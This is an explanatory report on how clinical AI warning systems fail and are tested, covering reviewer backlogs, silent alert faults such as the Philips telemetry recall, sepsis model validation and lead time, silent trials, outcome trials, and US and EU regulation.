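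On average, respondents assigned more responsibility to the three organisations than to the two individuals in every scenario. The gap was narrowest when the AI had escalated with low confidence and the clinician had agreed. The patient, whom respondents held least responsible throughout, lowers the average for individuals, so the clinician's own rating could have been as high as an organisation's.

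When the AI had not escalated, respondents blamed its developer 0.29 points more if it had been highly confident than if it had been unsure. When it had escalated, they held the clinician 0.16 points more responsible if the AI had been unsure. LaRocco and colleagues conclude that clinicians accept more liability when the system is open about its doubt. But the escalated scenarios also gave the clinician a chance to refuse and put the clinician's signature on the decision, and either could explain a greater share of the blame. Only the 0.16-point comparison directly tests how the AI's stated confidence affects the clinician's share, and that difference is small and exploratory.

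All these answers are stated preferences, mostly from one university hospital system. They do not show which screen leads to better prescriptions, and abstention can have a downside, as the missed treatments in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues show. The liability ratings are opinions about fairness, not predictions of what a court would decide. The survey also did not test whether clinicians would accept responsibility if they had less time than they wanted to review a case.

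### When many cases become unusual at once

Reviewers quickly fall behind when a single cause makes many cases unusual at once. Suppose a hospital system handles 120 cases an hour and refers 5 percent of them, or six, to a doctor who can review 12 an hour. Then the laboratory's blood analyser fails and, without blood counts, the system refers 30 percent, or 36 an hour. The queue grows by 24 patients an hour, so after two hours 48 are waiting, and the next to join will wait four hours.

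After the analyser is repaired, six new cases still arrive every hour, so the doctor reduces the queue by only six an hour and needs eight hours to clear it. The average referral rate over a month might still look manageable, because the two hours that caused the backlog barely change it.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, then wait for the reply. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars stood at intersections while they waited, adding to the congestion.

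According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, signals began to fail around noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 pm, the requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

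The 1,593 stops include some caused by traffic and other drivers, so not all of them were cars waiting for remote workers. The filing does not give the number of requests or how long the cars waited for answers, which would be the best measures of the overload.

SFCTA, the county transportation authority, recorded Waymo's explanation that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. City dispatchers called that line 31 times, and in at least one case emergency personnel spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. A backup channel needs its own staff to keep working when the main channel is full.

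Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable holding action for one car, but hundreds of cars waiting in the road can block a fire engine. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes the engineer Philip Koopman as saying, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." A designer therefore has to check that a holding action is still safe when every unit takes it at once.

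Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller. It has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and it can now mark a whole region as blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), cars that receive this information don't have to contact a remote worker at each dark signal. This removes the bottleneck but also a human check, so the change's safety depends on how well the cars handle dark intersections alone.

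A hospital could respond to the analyser failure in a similar way. The software should detect that the 36 hourly referrals have one cause and send a single message about it to the laboratory, which can fix the problem. Meanwhile, the software should sort the waiting patients by risk, because handling them in order of arrival could leave the sickest waiting for hours. The hospital also needs to decide in advance how long the queue can get before it calls in more staff or suspends the system.

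### Warnings that stop without notice

People working through a flooded queue can at least see the problem. In a silent failure, a monitor or message route stops working and nobody knows. *Outpatient Telemetry Correction*, a recall notice from the FDA, the US medical device regulator, describes a case in which monitoring continued but part of the message route failed.

The notice concerns a Philips service for people with suspected heart rhythm problems, who wear a monitor outside hospital. The monitor sends electrocardiogram data to an application, a cardiology technician reviews the events the application receives, and serious ones go to the clinician who ordered the monitoring. From July 2022 to July 2024, the application did not route some events properly, so no technician reviewed them.

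Some of the lost events met the criteria for contacting the clinician. They included ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be dangerous, and forms of heart block, in which electrical signals do not pass normally through the heart. An algorithm had already identified these episodes, so better detection would not have helped. A clinician who heard nothing could easily have concluded that the patient's rhythm was normal.

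The FDA knew of 109 reported injuries and two reported deaths related to the fault. These reports do not establish that the missing events caused the harm in each case, and they may leave out patients whose harm nobody connected with the fault. Philips (2025) attributes the fault to a "software configuration issue" and says it found the problem itself by "acting fast" on surveillance signals, but does not say when. The fault had lasted two years, and customers received the correction letter on 18 December 2024, five months after the affected period ended.

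Decision-support rules can fail just as quietly. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. They estimated the number of missed or extra alerts by comparing each alert's record with its usual volume:

| Alerts affected | Estimated effect | How the fault came to light |
|---|---:|---|
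| Thyroid tests for patients on amiodarone | 9,774 missed | By chance, after more than three years |
| Lead tests for two-year-olds | 176,708 missed | In a later review of alert records |
| Many reminders, after a software upgrade | 859,182 extra | Users reported it immediately |
| Antiplatelet drugs for heart patients | 69,592 extra | Users reported it almost immediately |

Users noticed the extra alerts at once. After the upgrade, for example, the system suggested a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy. The two faults that stopped alerts, however, gave users no visible sign. The estimates count alerts rather than patients, because one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

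The thyroid alert reminded doctors to order a yearly test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. In November 2009 the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the alert's rule. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code and still triggered reminders, while new patients did not. The number of reminders therefore fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones. A researcher discovered the fault in February 2013 while demonstrating the alert, and the hospital fixed it the next day.

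Someone had added conditions on sex and smoking status to the lead-test rule, apparently by mistake, without specifying which values should match. The conditions were always false, so the alert stopped for 850 days. Someone later removed the conditions, but the change log recorded neither edit. The alert was working again by the time the researchers found the gap, and they had to restore old backup tapes to learn what had happened.

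Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors responsible for hospital software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had experienced at least one malfunction. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and officers who had dealt with malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. The causes they reported most often were upgrades to the record software and changes to codes or data fields, each cited by 62 percent (Healthcare IT News, *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*). Wright, Ai and colleagues found similar patterns across organisations and record systems (*Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, 2018), so the Boston faults were not limited to that hospital's software.

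### Checking that a quiet system still works

A heartbeat is a short signal that a system sends at fixed intervals to show that it is running. If a ward monitor sends one every minute, a separate program can raise a technical alarm after three missed signals. That program needs its own power and network connection, or one fault could stop both the heartbeat and the alarm. The alarm has to go to someone who can restore the service, and the staff relying on the monitor need to be told that it is down.

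But a heartbeat shows only that the program is running. The Boston record system ran normally while its lead-test rule was disabled, and the Philips application kept receiving data.

An end-to-end test sends an artificial case through the whole chain and checks that the warning reaches the right person. For a heart monitor, the case could be a recording of a known dangerous rhythm, clearly marked as a test, that must appear on the technician's screen within a set time. The demonstration that exposed the amiodarone fault was an accidental test of this kind, in which the alert failed to appear for several test patients.

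The test case has to follow the same path as a new real one. A test patient created before November 2009 would have had the old amiodarone code and kept triggering the reminder. In the Philips case, only some events failed to reach their destination, so a single test event might have arrived. A hospital would need to test each type of event and each route, and repeat the tests after every upgrade or change of codes.

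A volume check compares the number of alerts with the usual number. Wright and colleagues fitted a line to each alert's counts during normal periods, allowing for long-term growth and quieter weekends, then subtracted the actual count from the predicted one. The lead-test fault removed about 208 alerts a day, so an automatic check of this kind could have caught it within a day or two.

Monitoring how often an alert appears works less well for rare alerts. If an alert appears once a week on average, at random times, there is a 37 percent chance of a week without one even when the rule works. The chance of three weeks without one is 5 percent. Slow declines are also hard to detect. The amiodarone reminder appeared 29 percent less often than expected over the whole fault, but the difference from one week to the next was slight, and a check that kept updating its baseline would have adapted to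 the decline. Dividing the number of reminders by the number of patients taking the drug, whichever code it was recorded under, would have made the fall easier to see.

Another check compares what enters a system with what leaves it. The application could number every heart event it receives, and any event that no technician had reviewed within, say, an hour would trigger an alarm. This could catch a fault like the one at Philips if the software numbered events before the point where the routing failed.

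| Check | Finds | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | A stopped program or lost connection | A running program with a disabled rule |
| End-to-end test | A break anywhere on the tested route | Faults that affect only other cases or routes |
| Expected volume | A sudden fall in a common alert | Rare alerts and slow declines |
| Matching events received and reviewed | Events lost between two points | Events that the system never registered |

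### Returning to manual observation

Once staff know that a monitor has failed, they have to check patients themselves, which takes time the ward may not have. If a set of observations takes five minutes, one round of a 30-bed ward takes two and a half hours of nursing time. Hourly rounds would occupy two or three nurses full-time, while rounds every four hours would need less than one. A workable plan might be to check the five highest-risk patients every hour and the rest every four hours, which would take about 56 minutes of nursing time an hour.

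The ward needs a recent list of those patients that staff can get without the failed system. They also need to practise manual observation, especially if the monitor normally does it for them. A message to the ward should give the time of the last reliable check, because a patient may have deteriorated since then.

After a fault is repaired, someone has to examine the data recorded while it was active and contact patients who need care. Philips left much of this work to clinicians, who had to log in to a website, acknowledge the correction letter and choose which patients' recordings the company should reprocess. Newly discovered urgent events appeared in a summary report on the same site. According to the FDA, Philips would not notify practices of these events through its routine channels, so clinicians who had not been warned the first time had to check the site to find out.

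## Testing whether the warnings work

When a test recording of a dangerous heart rhythm reaches the technician's screen, the hospital knows that the route works. It still doesn't know whether real warnings are correct, whether they arrive before staff notice the problem themselves, or whether patients do better because of them. Finding out takes several kinds of test:

| Test | Main measures | Leaves open |
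|---|---|---|
| Past records | Calibration in each patient group, alerts reviewed per true case, lead time over staff | Whether live data arrive in time |
| Held-out or injected faults | Share detected at a fixed false-alarm rate | Faults that nobody thought to include |
| Silent running | Alerts per patient-day, share of patients the system cannot assess | How staff respond |
| User experiment | Time to action, decisions when the system is right, wrong or abstains | Effects on patients |
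| Randomised trial | Patient outcomes | Which part of the system made the difference |

The later tests cost more, and a live trial exposes patients to the system's mistakes, so it makes sense to do the cheaper tests first.

### Past records

Duke Health developed the Sepsis Watch model for its own hospitals in North Carolina. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied it to 205,005 emergency department visits at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four sites, and they conclude that the model transfers well to a different setting.

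They also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. It ranged from 0.177 to 0.252, so on average only about one alert in four to six would be correct. This is compatible with the AUROC result because the AUROC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is. An AUPRC of 0.2 can still be far better than chance, because random alerts would score an AUPRC equal to the proportion of patients with sepsis.

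Neither figure gives the workload at the threshold a hospital will use. The number of alerts that staff review per true case comes closer, but it depends on how soon after the alert the illness has to appear to count. In the 2026 study of Epic's second sepsis model, Wong and colleagues counted 69 alerts in Michigan for each case that developed within four hours, 35 within 12 hours and 8 at any time during the stay, all at the same threshold. A short window suits an alert that sends a nurse to the bedside at once, while the whole stay suits a watch list. A hospital should choose the window before it sees the results, or it will be tempted to pick the one that makes them look best.

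Thresholds also transfer poorly between hospitals. The threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold could have missed many patients whom Michigan's would have caught.

Wong and colleagues also compared patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no group for which the model did much better or worse than the group's sepsis rate would predict. But they used AUROC and typical scores, which can look normal even when the stated risks are wrong for one group. If patients with a stated risk of 20 percent develop sepsis 20 percent of the time in one group and 10 percent in another, the model may still rank patients equally well within each group. A separate reliability diagram for each group would show the error.

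Any such check is imprecise for small groups. One of the four health systems had only 30 Asian patients with sepsis. If a model caught 18 of them, its true sensitivity for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 42 to 75 percent.

### Alerts that follow the clinician's suspicion

A model can appear to predict an illness when it has only detected that a doctor is already treating it. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first Epic Sepsis Model for this problem on 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan. The model used antibiotic orders as an input. They scored it three times, discarding more of the later predictions each time. They counted the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test that can show poor circulation) as the sign that staff suspected sepsis.

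| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before staff placed any of these orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85 percent of the stays with sepsis, staff had placed at least one of the orders before the patient met the official criteria. Sepsis occurred in 4.9 percent of all stays, so an alert before the first order, with a positive predictive value of 5 percent, carried almost no information.

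The AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance, may understate the model's performance. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score, and stopping at the first order may leave only a few hours of scores for a patient with sepsis, while a patient without it may have several days to reach a high one. Staff also order lactate tests and fluids for reasons other than sepsis. Even so, most of the difference between 0.87 and 0.62 came from predictions made after the patient already met the criteria, too late to be early warnings.

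Epic's second model holds up much better. Wong and colleagues measured how long before sepsis onset it crossed the threshold, then repeated the measurement against the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture:

| Health system | Median lead over sepsis onset | Median lead over staff |
|---|---:|---:|
| University of Michigan | 7.3 hours | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 10.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
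| Emory Healthcare | 1.9 hours | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 4.2 hours | 3.2 hours |

These medians cover only the patients the model flagged correctly. In Oregon, the lead over staff was zero for at least a quarter of them. Dutta and colleagues found that, for two of three sepsis definitions, the second model did no worse when they counted only predictions from before staff ordered cultures and intravenous antibiotics. When they counted only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for one of those definitions fell from at least 0.85 to 0.75. Staff may therefore order lactate when they first suspect sepsis, and a study that ignored those orders would overstate the model's performance.

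The official onset can also come long after a doctor would have acted. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition, which many models use. By that measure, an alert five hours before onset would be two hours late. The clinicians may have been quicker to suspect sepsis in a survey than they would be on a busy ward.

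A more direct test is to score the model only on patients whom staff had not yet suspected of having sepsis. *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* reports the model's performance separately for sepsis patients for whom staff had ordered a sepsis screen or blood culture within 30 minutes of triage and those for whom they had not. The patients in the second group matter most for an early warning, and they resemble the 183 patients whom Epic cited in defence of its first model.

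### Faults the system was never taught

Past records contain mostly familiar faults, so they provide few tests of how a system handles unknown ones. A developer with recordings of ten types of machine fault can create such a test by hiding one type, training the system on the other nine and checking whether it reports the tenth as an unidentified fault. The developer can then repeat the test, hiding each of the other types in turn.

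Any detector can catch every fault if it sounds constantly. The developer therefore has to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate first, such as one a month, and set the threshold using recordings of normal operation. Adjusting the threshold afterwards to catch the hidden faults would invalidate the test, because nobody can tune it to a fault that has not happened yet.

An average detection rate can hide a type of fault that the system never detects. In a test with 20 recordings of each of ten fault types, a system might detect all 20 for eight types, 10 for the ninth and none for the tenth. Its overall detection rate would be 85 percent, but the engineer most needs to know that it missed every recording of the tenth type.

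Testers can also inject faults into otherwise normal data. In a patient's record, they could delete the blood count, freeze the pulse at its last value or delay the readings by an hour. They would then count how often the system displayed "unable to assess" and how often it displayed "low risk". For medical images, *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls for a documented stress test before the system influences care. The test would use scans with, for example, severe distortion from metal implants or anatomy unlike the training data.

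Both methods are limited to faults the testers can imagine, so the hidden fault may resemble the known faults more than a real surprise would. Good results are evidence about the kinds of fault tested and should not be used to claim that the system detects unknown faults in general.

### Why no misses in 300 cases proves little

A supplier might report that its system has missed none of 300 dangerous cases. If the true miss rate were 1 percent, the chance of no misses in 300 cases would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. This record therefore rules out miss rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, but not lower rates. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so lowering it to 0.1 percent takes 3,000 cases without a miss.

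The test cases have to be dangerous ones, because a monitor's silence when a patient is healthy doesn't show whether it would miss a sick one. In one children's hospital system, sepsis occurred in about 0.34 percent of emergency visits. Collecting 300 sepsis cases there would take about 89,000 visits, and 3,000 would take about 890,000.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Three hundred alarms from ten patients provide much less evidence than one alarm from each of 300 patients. For the calculation to hold, someone must also recognise every miss. Penda's early audit of AI Consult found no unsafe advice, but a later review found some.

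### Silent running

In a silent trial, the system processes live data but nobody caring for the patients sees its output. This can reveal problems that past records hide, such as a laboratory result that reaches the software an hour after its timestamp. According to *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, this phase can test whether data are available, whether predictions arrive on time, how well calibrated they are and how many alerts the system would send. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds how often the system encounters patients it does not support, a measure that many evaluations leave out.

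Alerts per patient-day measure the workload a warning system would create for a ward. Published figures for Epic's second model in Michigan allow a rough estimate. The model produces 96 scores per patient per day, and at the study's threshold, about 4 percent of scores not followed by sepsis within 12 hours were still high enough to trigger an alert. That is roughly four alerts per patient-day, or about 115 a day on a 30-patient ward.

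Blocking repeat alerts for eight hours would limit them to three per patient per day, and the real number would be lower because high scores cluster in the same patients. When Wong and colleagues simulated this rule, it greatly reduced the number of alerts, though most of the remaining ones were still wrong. Alerts were also most frequent just after admission, so a hospital-wide daily average would understate the burden on the staff who receive new patients.

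*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial in England's National Health Service whose results helped staff choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. No radiologist saw the output, so the trial could not cause automation bias or measure how much the system would cause in normal use.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found no formal guidelines for running these trials. Adelaide University's announcement of the review, *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), describes wide variation in how researchers run them and what they measure. A supplier's statement that its product "passed a silent trial" therefore means little unless the supplier also explains how the trial was run and what it measured.

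A hospital that already depends on a system may be unable to silence it. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions of the Epic model silently, but the hospitals were using them to care for patients, so the new version ran live and only the old one ran silently.

### Treated patients who look like false alarms

When staff respond to alerts, they can prevent the outcomes that researchers use to judge whether the alerts were correct, which makes the system look less accurate. Suppose a system sends alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without help. If staff prevent 15 of these deteriorations, the records will show 25 correct alerts and 75 false ones, so the positive predictive value will appear to be 25 percent instead of 40 percent.

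Retraining on those records could make the system worse. It would learn that the 15 patients it helped to save were never in danger, and could then give similar patients lower scores. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, which describes how Duke introduced Sepsis Watch, warns of this feedback loop and says that any update to the model must account for it.

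The bias can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Under the definition that Wong and colleagues used, a patient has a suspected infection if staff order a culture and give at least two doses of antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do both can therefore help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, and the alert then counts as correct. This could have favoured Epic's new model over the old one, since only the new one was sending alerts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their results may overstate the new model's accuracy. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after it was introduced, which makes a large bias less likely.

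A similar problem affected *The silent trial*, which tested a tool for detecting blocked kidneys on ultrasound images. The researchers counted a kidney as blocked if surgeons operated on it, but that decision also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the patient's wishes. Running a tool silently prevents its alerts from affecting treatment, but staff still treat patients on their own suspicion, so some labels remain doubtful.

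Independent experts can reduce the problem by reviewing a sample of alerts and judging whether each patient needed attention at the time, regardless of what happened next. A randomised trial avoids it by comparing the outcomes of whole groups, so nobody has to decide whether each alert was right.

### User experiments

An experiment with clinicians can test one part of the design at a time, such as a colour or the wording of an abstention. The main measures are how often participants make the right decision and how long they take to act. Researchers should report both separately for cases where the system is right, wrong, silent or unable to answer, because good advice on easy cases can hide the damage from a false "normal".

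Warnings about the system's own uncertainty need the same test. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a monitor that tells radiologists whether to have more or less confidence in another AI's answer, and asks whether such warnings help overall when some are unnecessary. If a monitor flagged 20 of 100 scans, radiologists might correct three of the AI's errors but also change two right answers to wrong ones. They would have rechecked 20 scans for a net gain of one correct answer, and counting the errors the monitor flagged would not show how small that gain was.

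Experiments can still give misleading results if they are too artificial. The dispute over ChatGPT Health showed that the format of an answer can change the measured error rate. Participants who know researchers are watching may also answer alerts they would ignore at the end of a night shift. A small pilot on a real ward can check for this by recording how long staff take to respond, why they override alerts and what they do when the system stops working.

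### From faster treatment to better outcomes

Patients benefit only if a warning changes their care in time. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) examined this step in two emergency departments of a large American children's health system. When the model's score for a child crossed the threshold, an alert interrupted the nurse and prompted the team to meet and discuss sepsis. Once the researchers accounted for the threshold and the timing of alerts in practice, the model performed worse than its vendor had reported.

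| | Before the alert | With the alert |
|---|---:|---:|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 | 1,114 |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days among sepsis cases | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |

Children also received their first rapid dose of fluid 16.7 minutes sooner on average (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 31.8 minutes). For antibiotics, the interval ran from 19.1 minutes sooner to 0.1 minutes later, so the evidence that they came sooner was borderline. The fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

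The death rate may also have fallen because the alert led staff to identify more mild cases of sepsis, which would lower the share of children with sepsis who died even if the alert saved no one. Recorded sepsis rose from 276 to 336 cases per 100,000 emergency visits, while deaths among children with sepsis hardly changed, from 16.8 to 15.7 per 100,000 emergency visits. Sepsis may also have become more common during the study, which ran from 2021 to 2024, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate these explanations.

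A randomised trial could, but it would need about 4,000 children with sepsis in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 6.1 to 4.7 percent. Enrolling them at the rate these two departments saw such children would take about 14 years, and longer if the trial randomised whole departments, so several hospital systems would have to take part.

Researchers therefore often settle for process measures such as time to antibiotics. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* reports that studies of sepsis tools find benefits most consistently in these measures, but that such benefits do not necessarily lead to better patient outcomes. The AI Consult trial found better-rated decisions but no clear fall in treatment failures, while CONCERN's trial found fewer deaths. Time to treatment is a reasonable measure when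 other research has shown that the treatment works better when started sooner. Even then, a trial should count harms, such as antibiotics given to patients who had no infection.

### What regulators require

None of the main American and European rules on these systems requires them to state their confidence in each output, to be able to abstain, or to be tested on conditions they weren't trained on.

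The FDA's January 2026 guidance on clinical decision support mainly concerns which software counts as a medical device. Under American law, a tool for health professionals can fall outside the device rules if, among other conditions, they can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. LaRocco and colleagues say that the guidance makes this boundary clearer and that software that acts autonomously is regulated. Tools outside the device rules may reach hospitals before the FDA has reviewed any of the tests described here.

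The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers AI in products that count as devices. LaRocco and colleagues, who still cite it as a draft in 2026, say it relies on overall accuracy, results for subgroups and model cards, which are short standard summaries of how a model works and performs. They distinguish this documentation, which describes the system at release, from a record of the confidence and reasoning behind each decision. A hospital can find the average error rate in a model card, but a doctor cannot learn from it that today's patient is unlike the training data. FDA guidance is not legally binding, so even a final version would only recommend what developers should show.

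The EU AI Act is binding, and three of its articles on high-risk systems are relevant:

- Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could affect it and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system.
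- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and as much resilience as possible to errors and faults, including those in the system's surroundings. Systems that keep learning after release must also limit feedback loops.

Article 13 is meant to help users interpret a system's output. A developer could display a confidence figure for this purpose, but the article does not specify one. Article 14 gives a person the power to stop a system, so it does not oblige the system itself to withhold a doubtful answer. Article 15 comes closest to requiring a test on unknown faults, since a developer could hardly demonstrate resilience without trying some unexpected inputs, but it does not specify which test to use.

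Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 also delayed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as emergency patient triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Few suppliers seem to do more than the rules require after release. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review which found that only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI health tools had a plan for monitoring once in use. Until the rules change, a hospital that wants calibrated confidence, abstention or tests on unfamiliar faults will have to require them in its purchase contract or do the testing itself.
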